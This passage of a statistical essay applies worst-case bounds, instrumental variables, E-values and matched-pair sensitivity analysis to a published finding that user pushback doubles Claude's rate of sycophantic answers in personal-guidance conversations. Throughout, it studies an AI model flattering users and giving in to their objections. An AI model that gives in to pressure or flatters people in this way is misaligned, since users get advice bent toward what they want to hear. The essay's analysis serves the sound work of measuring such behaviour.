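Under this assumption, the rate with universal pushback is at most 18%, and the rate without any pushback is at least 9%. The upper bound on the effect therefore falls to 0.09, the raw difference between the published rates. By itself, the assumption leaves the lower bound at −0.20.

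| Assumption | Average effect of pushback | Causal risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 11.5 |
| Pushback never lowers sycophancy | 0 to 0.80 | 1 to 11.5 |
| Conversations with pushback at least as sycophantic under either condition | −0.20 to 0.09 | 0.12 to 2 |
| Both | 0 to 0.09 | 1 to 2 |
| No confounding (m₁ = r₁ and m₀ = r₀) | 0.09 | 2 |

Manski and Pepper warn that monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection are easy to confuse. If a model becomes more sycophantic whenever a user objects, but users object mostly in conversations where it was being frank, the response assumption is true and the selection assumption could be false.

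Some evidence supports the second assumption. People push back more in relationship conversations, where Claude is also more often sycophantic. At sycophancy rates of 25% for relationships and about 6.8% for everything else, the mix of topics alone would make the rate about 0.9 percentage points higher in conversations with pushback than in the rest. This figure is rough because the rates already include any effect of pushback. One-sided storytelling, the earlier example of a hidden user factor, would shift the difference in the same direction.

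The main reason to doubt it is that frank first answers may provoke more objections than flattering ones, as noted earlier. Without the objections, those conversations might have stayed frank, in which case m₀ would be below 9%.

The upper end rises much more if the assumption about m₁ fails than if the one about m₀ does. If m₀ were zero, no conversation with pushback would have been sycophantic without it. The upper end would then rise only from 0.09 to 0.10, as long as m₁ stayed at or below 18%, because few conversations had pushback. But if m₁ were 30%, meaning that users who didn't push back would have got a sycophantic answer 30% of the time by doing so, the upper end would be 0.19. That could happen if people mostly argue about questions on which Claude is confident, since it might give in more readily on others.

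An analyst can avoid m₁, the more heavily weighted unknown, by restricting the claim to conversations in which users did push back. The average effect in those conversations is r₁ − m₀, which lies between −0.82 and 0.18 with no assumptions. If pushback never lowers sycophancy and m₀ is at least 9%, it lies between 0 and 0.09. This interval is the same as before, but it no longer depends on how Claude would have treated people who never objected. The narrower claim is also arguably closer to what "Claude gives in under pressure" means.

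### Monotone instruments

Manski and Pepper treat the selection assumption as a special case of the monotone instrumental variable assumption. A monotone instrumental variable is a recorded feature v for which the average potential outcome under each condition never falls as v rises. If v is the exposure itself, the assumption is called monotone treatment selection. It may be easier to defend the broader assumption with another feature as v.

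One candidate in a chat log is how one-sided the user's opening message is, which a classifier could grade before any pushback. We would assume that one-sided openings lead to at least as much sycophancy as balanced ones, whether or not the user later objects. This assumption would fail if a blatantly one-sided story made Claude more cautious.

Assuming that balanced conversations would be no more sycophantic than one-sided ones narrows the bounds. Suppose that half of the conversations open in a balanced way and half are one-sided, that users push back in 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, and that 15% and 20% of the conversations with pushback, respectively, are sycophantic. If everyone pushed back, the sycophancy rate could be as high as 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 = 91.5% in balanced conversations and 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 = 76% in one-sided ones. The assumption lowers the ceiling for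 balanced conversations to 76% as well. If the sycophancy rates in conversations without pushback are 7% and 12%, the assumption tightens no other bound, and the width of the interval for the average effect falls from 1 to about 0.92.

That is a small gain for a substantial assumption, and an earlier study had a similar result. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper used scores on an armed forces aptitude test as a monotone instrument to study how schooling affects wages. The worst-case bounds already rose with the score, nearly as the assumption required, so imposing it changed them very little. However, they obtained fairly tight bounds when they combined both monotonicity assumptions.

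### Ordinary instruments

An ordinary instrument satisfies the stricter condition that average potential outcomes are equal at every value of v. The analyst can then calculate worst-case bounds separately for each value and keep only the range they all share. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives an example with three clinicians whose patients have the same chance of survival under a treatment. Their separate bounds on that chance are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1, which overlap only from 0.5 to 0.6. The first clinician's interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't tighten the result because the third sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper.

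An instrument for pushback would have to change how often users object without otherwise affecting how Claude responds. Suppose a company shows a "Challenge this answer" button to a random half of its users. For users without the button, the figures are the same as in the guidance example. For users with the button, 40% of conversations contain pushback, and the rate of sycophancy is 17% in those conversations and 8% in the rest. The bounds for the two groups are as follows.

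| Invented experiment | Rate if all push back | Rate if none push back |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 2.8% to 87.1% | 7.6% to 23.3% |
| Button | 6.8% to 66.8% | 4.8% to 44.8% |
| Range common to both | 6.8% to 66.8% | 7.6% to 23.3% |

The average effect then lies between about −0.17 and 0.59. The width has shrunk from 1 to 0.76, a reduction equal to the button's effect on the pushback rate (40% minus 15.7%). Even a change that made every user object would not determine the effect's sign. If 18% of conversations were then sycophantic, the effect would lie between −0.05 and 0.10, because we still wouldn't know how many of the conversations with objections in the group without the button would have been sycophantic if the users hadn't objected. Finding that out would require another group in which nobody objects, which would make the study an experiment on pushback itself.

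Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but an instrument also must not itself change the model's behaviour. Manski and Pepper point out that "v does not affect the response" can mean either that groups with different values of v have the same average potential outcomes, which the bounds require, or that changing v in any one case would not change its outcome. With random assignment, the second implies the first.

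The button could easily violate this assumption. If it inserts a stock phrase, Claude is responding to a different kind of objection from the ones people write themselves. Users who see the button might also word their first messages more combatively. But a language model responds only to its input and settings, so a company could at least check that the button adds nothing to the input when nobody clicks it. Researchers who use instruments in medicine or economics rarely have such a direct check.

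Staged model releases are common, but they are worse candidates for an instrument. Suppose a new version reaches some users a week before others, and its blunter first answers provoke more arguments. The new version may also change how Claude handles an objection, since Anthropic says that many things change with each generation of model. The release is therefore not a valid instrument for pushback, even if the company chose the early users at random.

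Model version might still serve as a monotone instrument. In Anthropic's stress tests, which continued real conversations that had already gone wrong, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were less sycophantic than their predecessors. An analyst could therefore assume that the older version is at least as sycophantic as the newer one, whether or not the user pushes back. That assumption is reasonable, but the tests cover only difficult conversations, and early and late users would also need to be comparable. If paying customers get the new version first, differences between them and other users could reverse the assumed order.

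The data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that if the separate bounds have no value in common, the assumption of equal average outcomes must be false. This test is weak here because bounds of 2.8% to 87.1% and 6.8% to 66.8% would overlap even if the button had a sizeable effect of its own.

Many researchers would compute a single number from such an experiment instead of bounds. In the example, the overall rate of sycophancy is 10.4% without the button and 11.6% with it. Dividing this difference by the difference in pushback gives roughly 0.05. If the button never discourages anyone from objecting, 0.05 is the average effect of objecting among users who objected only because they saw the button, which economists call a local average treatment effect. Manski criticises this practice for giving up relevance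 in exchange for a precise answer. Whether the criticism applies depends on the question. A company deciding whether to keep the button needs exactly this number, but the log-based claim is about users who argue without being prompted, and the number does not describe them.

### Sampling error and large logs

All of these intervals treat the observed rates as exact. In a finite sample, both ends of the range have sampling error, and a confidence interval should allow for it. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that contains the whole range with 95% probability from one that contains the true effect with 95% probability. The second can be a little shorter.

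The reason is that the true effect is a single number. If the range is wide, that number can be close to the lower end or the upper end, but not both, so sampling error can push it outside on only one side. The interval extends each end by C standard errors, and C solves

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the width of the range and s is the larger of the two standard errors. When Δ is many times larger than s, C is about 1.645. As Δ shrinks to zero, C rises to the familiar 1.96. Without this adjustment, the interval could be shorter for an effect that the data only partly pin down than for one they pin down completely.

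If we treat the pushback share as a direct count from 37,657 conversations, each end of the worst-case range has a standard error of about 0.002. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.208 to 0.799, a width of 1.007. With a hundred times as many conversations, the width would be 1.0007. More data can't bring it below 1, because each new conversation also has a potential outcome we don't observe. Sampling error matters slightly more under the two monotonicity assumptions. The lower end is then zero by assumption, and sampling error raises the upper end from 0.09 to about 0.099.

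Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the most general version of this method relies on an unstated assumption that the analyst can estimate the width of the range unusually precisely. This assumption can cause problems when the range may be very narrow. The worst-case range for the effect of pushback avoids these problems because its width is always 1.

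With an instrument, the lower bound is the highest of several lower estimates and the upper bound is the lowest of several upper estimates, so chance errors tend to make the range too narrow. In simulations, Manski and Pepper found that this error grew with the number of groups and shrank with the size of the sample. They also say that the usual confidence intervals, including those of Imbens and Manski, do not appear to apply. An instrument with two values poses little risk in a log of several million conversations. Dividing the same log into thousands of small groups would be riskier, because the bounds would look more informative than they are.

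### Whether to report bounds this wide

The obvious complaint is that we learn almost nothing from an interval of −0.20 to 0.80. Statisticians have long made similar complaints. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case approach to survey nonresponse. Cochran later played it down, Manski recounts, because he thought the resulting values were too large to be useful.

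The complaint is mostly fair for pushback, where the worst-case interval has very little value as an estimate of how Claude reacts to pressure. The interval rules out an average reduction in sycophancy of more than about 20 points, but nobody had proposed a reduction that large, and the interval would be nearly the same if the two published rates were equal.

Manski defends worst-case bounds because the alternative often involves pretending to know more than we do. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the worst-case range and see how much each further assumption narrows it. Molinari recommends reporting results this way, starting with the data alone and adding assumptions step by step.

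The assumption of no confounding sets m₁ equal to r₁ and m₀ equal to r₀. The log contains neither m₁ nor m₀, so no number of logged conversations could contradict the assumption. An analyst who reports "pushback doubles sycophancy" has made this assumption whether or not they mention it.

Reporting the steps also shows which assumptions readers disagree about. Someone who accepts both monotonicity assumptions should conclude that the causal risk ratio is at most the published doubling, and that there may be no effect. Someone who doubts the selection assumption should mainly ask how Claude would have answered the users who stayed quiet. An analyst can also choose a middle option between these assumptions and none by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding is, as Rosenbaum's methods do.

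Manski also argues that people can make decisions using a range, without first choosing one value inside it. He favours a rule called minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a company is building a debating tool in which every user will push back. It could retrain Claude so that pushback has no effect, but it considers the downsides of retraining as bad as sycophancy in a share c of the conversations.

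With the worst-case bounds, the largest regret from leaving Claude alone is 0.80 − c, and the largest regret from retraining is c + 0.20, since the company might remove a helpful effect. The rule favours retraining if c is below 0.30. With both monotonicity assumptions, these regrets fall to 0.09 − c and c, and the threshold drops to 0.045. A company that took the observed difference at face value would use a threshold of 0.09.

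So the bounds lead to very different decisions under different assumptions. The threshold of 0.30 is more than three times the observed difference, mainly because many conversations contain neither pushback nor sycophancy, and the log doesn't show how Claude would have answered an objection in them.

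## E-values: the strength a hidden factor needs to explain a risk ratio

In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because the same genes could make people more likely to smoke and develop the disease. Nobody could measure or adjust for such genes. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues instead considered how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers.

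Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) summarise the argument in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking has no effect, a hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. Nobody had found such a factor, so confounding alone was not a believable explanation.

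Some algebra shows why. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who have the hidden cause and f₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. Let the risk of cancer be s₁ for people with the hidden cause and s₀ for people without it. If smoking has no effect, the observed risk ratio is

[f₁s₁ + (1 − f₁)s₀] / [f₀s₁ + (1 − f₀)s₀].

If nobody got cancer without the hidden cause, s₀ would be zero and the ratio would be f₁/f₀. Any other cancers bring the ratio closer to 1, so it can't exceed f₁/f₀. It can't exceed s₁/s₀ either, because the top of the fraction is at most s₁ and the bottom is at least s₀. Cornfield's condition, in its full form, is that f₁/f₀ and s₁/s₀ must both be at least as large as the observed risk ratio. (The part about s₁/s₀ came later, from Schlesselman.)

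In the guidance example, a hidden factor that fully explains the doubling must be at least twice as common in conversations with pushback and must at least double the rate of sycophancy. When Jain and colleagues gave models a memory profile of the user, sycophancy rose by at most 45%. If memory has a similar effect on Claude in guidance conversations, it can't fully explain the doubling, even if everyone who pushed back used memory and nobody else did.

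### The bounding factor

Each half of Cornfield's condition limits one association and allows the other to be infinitely strong. A real factor has two finite associations, so it produces less confounding than either limit alone would suggest. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two. In the notation used here, a is the factor's association with the exposure, meaning the largest value of

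Pr(U = u | A = 1) / Pr(U = u | A = 0)

over all levels u of the hidden factor. Its association with the outcome, b, is the largest ratio between the outcome rates at any two levels of the factor, comparing only conversations with the same exposure status. Their bounding factor is

B = ab / (a + b − 1),

and the causal risk ratio is at least the observed risk ratio divided by B.

For a factor that is either present or absent, the formula follows from the rates in the last section. Recall that r₀ is the sycophancy rate in conversations without pushback, and m₀ is the rate that the conversations with pushback would have had without it. Confounding makes these two rates differ. If the factor multiplies the rate by b, and f₁ and f₀ are now its shares in conversations with and without pushback, then

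m₀ / r₀ = [1 + (b − 1)f₁] / [1 + (b − 1)f₀].

For a given f₁, this ratio is largest when f₀ takes its smallest possible value, f₁/a. The ratio then rises with f₁ and peaks at f₁ = 1, when every conversation with pushback has the factor. Its value there is b / [1 + (b − 1)/a], which simplifies to B.

The bound also holds for a hidden factor with more than two levels. The outcome rate at each level lies between the lowest rate and the highest, so we can treat each level as a mixture of those two extremes. This gives a two-level factor, and Ding and VanderWeele prove that its association with the exposure is no greater than a. The bound therefore covers several hidden factors acting together, as long as a and b describe their combined strength.

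The same argument shows that m₁, the rate that conversations without pushback would have had with it, is at least r₁/B. The worst-case bounds let m₀ rise to 1 and m₁ fall to 0. If a and b are both at most 2, B is 4/3, so m₀ is at most 12% and m₁ at least 13.5%. The average effect of pushback is then at least 4.7 percentage points, compared with a worst-case lower bound of −20 points, and the causal risk ratio is at least 1.5. (In the toy case of warm and terse users, B is 2, slightly more than the false ratio of 1.86.)

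The title of Ding and VanderWeele's paper, "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions," needs a qualification, which they supply themselves. We can say how strong a and b must be to explain the data without assuming anything about the hidden factor. But concluding that the causal risk ratio is at least 1.5 requires assuming that a and b are no greater than 2, and no one can confirm that from a log if the factor wasn't coded.

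### From a curve to a single number

To explain away a risk ratio of 2, a hidden factor needs a bounding factor of at least 2. For each a greater than 2, the smallest b that could be enough is 2(a − 1)/(a − 2).

| Association with pushback (a) | Smallest sufficient association with sycophancy (b) |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | None is enough |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2.25 |

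VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce this curve to one number by setting a equal to b. If E is their common value and RR the observed risk ratio, then E²/(2E − 1) = RR, which rearranges to E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0. The larger solution is the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

When the observed ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. For pushback, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41.

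The E-value means that at least one of the two associations must reach 3.41 for a hidden factor to explain the doubling. The other can be lower, though Cornfield's condition requires each to be at least 2. For example, a factor with a = 5 and b = 2.67 could explain the doubling. A factor that meets both conditions may still be too weak. One with a = 3.5 and b = 2.1 has a bounding factor of only 1.6, below the 2 needed.

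VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the grader scored all 37,657 guidance conversations, the lower limit is about 1.875 before rounding, and its E-value is 3.16. More conversations would move this figure towards 3.41 but not beyond it, because the E-value depends on the size of the association. Rounding in the published rates matters more than sampling error here, since it allows E-values from 3.09 to 3.78.

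Less confounding could weaken the claim without overturning it. If a and b were both 2, a hidden factor could account for half of the excess, reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.5. For comparison, Ding and VanderWeele calculate an E-value of 20.95 for an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain that result, Fisher's gene would have needed to be stronger than Cornfield's condition alone implies.

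### What a factor of 3.41 would look like

A factor with a and b equal to 3.41 explains the whole doubling only if it occurs in every conversation with pushback. About 40% of conversations would have the factor, and users would push back in 39% of those and in none of the others. Claude would be sycophantic in 18% of conversations with the factor and 5.3% of those without it. Hardly any user trait would fit, since people of every kind sometimes object. A factor that occurs in only some of the conversations with pushback has to be stronger.

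| Share of pushback conversations with the factor | Value of both a and b needed to explain the doubling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 7.7 |

If fewer than about 10% of the conversations with pushback had the factor, it could not fully explain the doubling. Even if Claude were sycophantic in every conversation that had the factor, the overall rate with pushback would stay below 18%. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) therefore suggest avoiding the E-value when the analyst knows the hidden factor is rare.

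They also warn that *a* compares how common the factor is with and without pushback, not, as people expect, how common pushback is with and without the factor. Suppose users who are convinced that their partner is to blame push back in 30% of conversations, everyone else does so in 10%, and the overall rate is 15.7%. Then *a* is only about 2.3, not the 3 you get by dividing 30% by 10%.

Something as ordinary as conversation length could exceed 3.41, even though these points make that value look hard to reach. In the earlier example where length alone produced almost the published pattern, long conversations were 4.4 times as common among conversations with pushback as among the rest. They were also 4.4 times as likely as short ones to include a sycophantic answer. Those numbers were hypothetical but not extreme. An analyst who thinks only about users' personalities could easily overlook a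 factor this strong.

Anthropic did code one such factor, the topic of the conversation. Based on the published figures, relationship conversations are about 1.4 times as common among conversations with pushback as among the others, and their sycophancy rate is about 3.7 times the rate elsewhere. The association with sycophancy is stronger than the E-value, but the association with pushback is below Cornfield's minimum of 2. If these figures reflected only the effect of topic, the uneven mix of relationship and other conversations would inflate the pushback ratio by a factor of about 1.10, and correcting for it would reduce the ratio from 2 to roughly 1.8.

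### The relationship gap

The sycophancy rates of 25% in relationship conversations and about 6.8% elsewhere give a risk ratio of 3.67 and an E-value of about 6.8. The E-value matches the 6.8% rate only by coincidence. Because the published percentages are rounded, the E-value could be anywhere from about 5.9 to 7.9.

That is twice the E-value for pushback, but it doesn't make the claim about relationships twice as secure. VanderWeele and colleagues note that comparing people who weigh 300 pounds with people who weigh 80 will usually yield a larger E-value than comparing people who weigh 170 pounds with people who weigh 169. But the 300-pound and 80-pound groups also differ more in other ways, so the analyst needs a larger E-value to be equally confident.

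Topics are an extreme case of this, because many other features of the text come with them. A feature that appeared in 90% of relationship conversations and 5% of the rest would have an a of 18. It would explain the whole gap if it multiplied the sycophancy rate by about 4.7, well below the E-value of 6.8. The E-value sets a equal to b, so it describes a hidden factor that is moderately related to both the topic and sycophancy. In conversation logs, many possible hidden factors are almost perfectly tied to the topic and need only a moderate effect on the model to explain the gap.

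### Can pushback explain it?

Cornfield's reasoning can also test an explanation that someone has actually proposed. Anthropic's first reason for the relationship gap was more frequent pushback. As we saw, this explains little if pushback doubles sycophancy whatever the topic. With pushback rates of 21% and 15%, the expected ratio is only

(1 + 0.21) / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 1.05.

The observed ratio is 3.67. Dividing out the contribution of pushback leaves a ratio of about 3.5 to explain, which has an E-value of 6.4.

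Suppose the doubling understates the effect of pushback. A stronger effect would raise the expected ratio, but only up to a ceiling. If Claude were sycophantic only when users pushed back, the ratio would equal the ratio of the two pushback rates, 21/15, or 1.4. No effect of pushback that is the same across topics, however strong, could produce a larger ratio. To account for the whole gap, pushback would have to be at least 3.67 times as common in relationship conversations. (Pushback is a mediator here, not a confounder, since the topic may lead people to argue. The arithmetic is the same, but it measures how much of the gap the difference in pushback could carry.)

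Pushback could explain more if it had a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere. Suppose that, without pushback, Claude is sycophantic in 9% of conversations on every topic. To reach 25% across all relationship conversations, it would have to be sycophantic in about 85% of those with pushback. Since the published rate for all conversations with pushback is 18%, the rate on other topics would have to be only about 5%, which means pushback would make Claude less sycophantic on those topics. These percentages are approximate, but any version of this pattern is hard to believe.

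Anthropic's other reason, that Claude hears only one side of a story, could explain much more of the gap. If every relationship conversation and 20% of other conversations relied on one person's account of someone else, sycophancy rates of 25% in conversations with one-sided accounts and 2.3% in those without them would produce the whole gap. This elevenfold difference is large but conceivable. But if more than about 27% of the other conversations were one-sided, this reason could not explain the whole gap either. Complaints about a manager are usually one-sided too, and career questions make up 26% of all the guidance conversations.

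A classifier could check how common one-sided accounts are in each domain, but the post gives no such count. Even if they explained the whole gap, it would still be true that users get flattering advice most often in spirituality and relationship conversations. The claim that Claude has a particular disposition to flatter people about love would be false, though, because Claude would be just as flattering about a one-sided account of a dispute at work.

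### Why there is no threshold for a large E-value

VanderWeele and Ding propose no cut-off for E-values because they saw how the 0.05 threshold for p-values harmed research. They observe that in biomedicine and the social sciences, factors that double or triple the risk of an outcome occur but are not especially common, and that factors this strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome are rarer still. VanderWeele and colleagues add that how to judge an E-value depends on the outcome. An E-value of 2 is more impressive for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because some known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or ten.

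Refusals are more like suicide in this respect. A model may refuse almost no ordinary requests and a large share of requests for hacking help, so a difference in wording could easily multiply the refusal rate by 20. An E-value of 3 would therefore be weak evidence that the model dislikes a topic. Fewer measurements exist of how strongly features of a conversation affect sycophancy, but researchers can obtain them by re-running logged conversations with one feature changed.

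Without such comparisons, people tend to interpret an E-value however they like. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed papers published through 2018 and found 516 E-values in 87 of them. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely to, so the size of the E-value apparently had little to do with their conclusion.

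An E-value of 3.41 looks high by the standard of those papers, but it would be much stronger evidence if it had been calculated after adjusting for topic, length and the content of Claude's first answer. The published comparison of conversations with and without pushback adjusts for nothing, so these factors could still explain the result. Medical researchers usually adjust for factors such as age and income before calculating an E-value, so the hidden factor must have the required strength after that adjustment.

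In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that the review documents misuse. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific factor that might still be confounding the result, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. They want researchers to name such factors, report an E-value for the interval, and compare the E-value with the associations of measured factors. They also defend reporting E-values by noting that 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

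Xiang and colleagues tested whether language models could help with this kind of analysis. They gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the details of four published health studies with 11 E-values between them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated every value correctly, while DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. The models differed more in their judgments, especially when the E-value was low. For a result with an E-value of 1.32, Claude thought confounding was "highly likely" to explain it and ChatGPT thought this was only possible. DeepSeek gave the same verdict of "possibly" in all 11 cases. These models are now more than a generation old, and the calculation was never the hard part. (The formula printed in the paper is itself wrong for risk ratios below 1, because it omits the inversion. For a ratio of 0.80 it gives 1.2, not the correct 1.81 in the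 paper's results.)

### Many weak factors and a few extreme conversations

Critics have argued that the E-value can overstate or understate how well a result holds up against hidden confounding. In 2019, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum argued that a high value may offer little assurance, since dozens of modest unknown factors could be strong in combination. Greenland argued in 2020 that a low value can make a study look worse than it is, because adjusting for strong recorded factors such as age and sex may already remove much of the confounding from unrecorded ones.

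Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that E-values can be both for the same data. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to compare psychiatric diagnoses among people who had and had not taken certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. For a simulation, they assumed that 14 recorded factors accounted for all the confounding, so they could leave some out and calculate exactly how strong the omitted factors were.

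With all 14 factors left out, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of the correct 1.15, a bias of about 7%. The E-value was 1.79, close to the medians in the literature review. But the omitted factors had an a of at least 9.93 and a b of 261. An analyst who guessed these strengths correctly would have concluded only that the causal risk ratio was at least 0.13. Adjusting for the five most influential factors reduced the bias to below 1% but raised the lower bound only to 0.70.

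The values of a and b are so large because both are maxima. With 14 factors, b compares the combination of traits with the highest risk to the combination with the lowest, and hardly any patients have either. The same thing can happen with a few weak factors in a log. For example, four independent user traits might each be present in 30% of conversations with pushback and 20% of the rest, and each multiply the sycophancy rate by 1.5. For the four traits combined, a and b are each 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, well above the E-value of 3.41. Their bounding factor is 2.8, but the risk ratio they produce is only 1.045⁴, or about 1.19. It would take roughly 16 such traits to produce a ratio of 2.

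The problem is worse for text than for medical records. Almost every long conversation contains some sequence of words that appears in no other. If U is the full wording of the conversation, a is infinite and the bounding factor is b. The E-value is useful for text only if the analyst uses a coarser description for U, such as whether the user's account is one-sided.

VanderWeele and colleagues defend such simplification. In their example, a hidden factor can take unlimited values, with an infinite a and a b of 55.6. Grouping it into five categories reduces these to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for the categories brings the estimate within 1% of the truth. A reader can therefore compare the E-value with the strength of the grouped factor and introduce only a small error. Sjölander and Greenland accept the mathematics but doubt that researchers can guess the strength of a hypothetical grouping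 of something they never measured. This worry is reasonable for user traits such as patience but less serious for features of the text, because an analyst with access to the log can code a rough version of the feature and see how strong it is.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when hidden factors might jointly increase the outcome fivefold. VanderWeele and colleagues think it may then be time to look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland reply that values this high are easy to reach even when the actual bias is small, and they would continue with a more detailed analysis. Both sides agree that the E-value works best for a single known factor. For the pushback claim, it is therefore useful for judging a specific factor, such as memory or conversation length, but a poor guide to the combined effect of all unrecorded differences between users.

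Another complaint is that the E-value adds no new information, since it is calculated from the risk ratio alone. VanderWeele and colleagues concede this but think the conversion helps, because most people can't do it in their heads. They describe two studies with a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a lower confidence limit of 1.04 and the other with 1.12. Most readers would find the studies about equally convincing, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49. This is a fair defence of the E-value as a unit of measurement, but it doesn't answer the objection that rates of 18% and 9% give an E-value of 3.41 whether they come from a chatbot log or a carefully adjusted medical study.

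### Rare and common outcomes

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that Cornfield's approach works best for yes-or-no outcomes measured as risk ratios. Many studies instead report odds ratios, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the odds ratio directly if the outcome occurs in less than about 15% of cases, and using its square root if the outcome is more common.

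The two rates in the pushback comparison, 9% and 18%, fall on either side of that threshold. Their odds ratio is 2.22, which gives an E-value of 3.9 if used directly and 2.3 if its square root is used. Neither is close to 3.41, the E-value from the actual risk ratio of 2. When both rates are available, it is better to calculate the risk ratio from them than to approximate it.

The choice of which outcome to count makes an even larger difference. Claude avoided sycophancy in 82% of conversations with pushback and 91% of those without it. The ratio of these rates, after inversion, is 1.11, so the same data now give an E-value of 1.46 instead of 3.41.

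The two E-values are consistent because b changes along with the outcome. A factor that raises sycophancy from 5% to 18% multiplies the sycophancy rate by 3.6, but it lowers the rate of frank conversations only from 95% to 82%, a ratio of 1.16. When an outcome is common, b can't be very large. For example, if at least 82% of conversations are frank at every level of the hidden factor, b for frankness can't exceed 1/0.82, or about 1.22. An E-value of 1.46 for frankness could therefore be as hard to reach as a much higher one for sycophancy, so comparing the two numbers directly would be a mistake.

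## Rosenbaum and marginal sensitivity models for matched conversations

An E-value is more informative once the analyst has adjusted for the differences that the log records. One simple method is matching, in which the analyst pairs each conversation that has the exposure with a similar one that lacks it, then compares outcomes within the pairs. Paul Rosenbaum published a sensitivity analysis for matched pairs in 1987, and Zhiqiang Tan proposed a related model in 2006 that doesn't need pairs. The E-value describes a hidden factor by its associations with the exposure and the outcome, while Rosenbaum and Tan each use one number that limits how strongly the factor can affect the exposure, with no limit on its effect on the outcome.

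### How to match conversations

A conversation in which the user's second message is an objection can be matched with one in which the second message does something else, such as asking for more detail. The two conversations should agree on model version, language and topic, because each may affect both how people argue and how Claude answers. They should also have about the same amount of text before the second message, rather than the same total length. If the log has a label for whether Claude's first answer was sycophantic, the pair should agree on that too. The outcome is Claude's next answer, and the analyst should choose all the pairs before looking at any outcomes.

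The guidance example has roughly 5,900 conversations with pushback and 31,700 without it, or more than five possible partners for each objection. That surplus disappears quickly when the analyst matches on several variables. Nine topics, four model versions, ten languages and five length bands make 1,800 combinations, which average 21 conversations each, about three of them with pushback. Many combinations involving less common languages would be empty. If the analyst drops conversations without a partner, the claim covers only the rest, which may be mostly English conversations about popular topics.

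Matching on categories requires only a table of joint counts, because any conversation with pushback can pair with any conversation without it in the same combination of categories. Outside researchers could therefore do this analysis without access to the conversations if the tallies Anthropic released included those counts.

Matching on topic balances unrecorded differences between conversations only to the extent that they are correlated with topic, whereas random assignment would balance them on average. For example, two conversations labeled "relationships" may be about a divorce and a crush, and one user may be far more certain of being right than the other. The standard theory also assumes that matched conversations have exactly the same recorded features, but Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) note in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile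 bootstrap* that researchers often don't enforce this strictly.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

Suppose that two matched conversations had probabilities e₁ and e₂ of containing pushback, given the hidden factor as well as the recorded features. The corresponding odds are o₁ = e₁/(1 − e₁) and o₂ = e₂/(1 − e₂). Rosenbaum's parameter gamma, written Γ, is the largest factor by which these odds may differ in any pair:

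1/Γ ≤ o₁/o₂ ≤ Γ.

If gamma is 1, the two matched conversations were equally likely to be the one with the objection. If gamma is 2, a hidden factor may have doubled the odds of an objection in one relative to the other.

By construction, exactly one conversation in each pair has pushback. The probability that the first has it and the second does not is e₁(1 − e₂), and the probability of the reverse is e₂(1 − e₁). The chance that the objection is in the first conversation is therefore

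e₁(1 − e₂) / [e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)] = o₁ / (o₁ + o₂).

Since o₁ is at most Γ times o₂, this chance is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). By the same argument it is at least 1/(1 + Γ), as *A First Course in Causal Inference* also shows.

Rosenbaum's method tests the hypothesis that pushback made no difference in any conversation. If that is true, each conversation would have had the same outcome with or without the objection. Pairs in which both conversations are sycophantic, or neither is, then look the same whichever one has the pushback, so they provide no evidence. The evidence comes from discordant pairs, in which only one conversation is sycophantic. The analyst counts how often that conversation is also the one with pushback. (Statisticians know this count as McNemar's test.)

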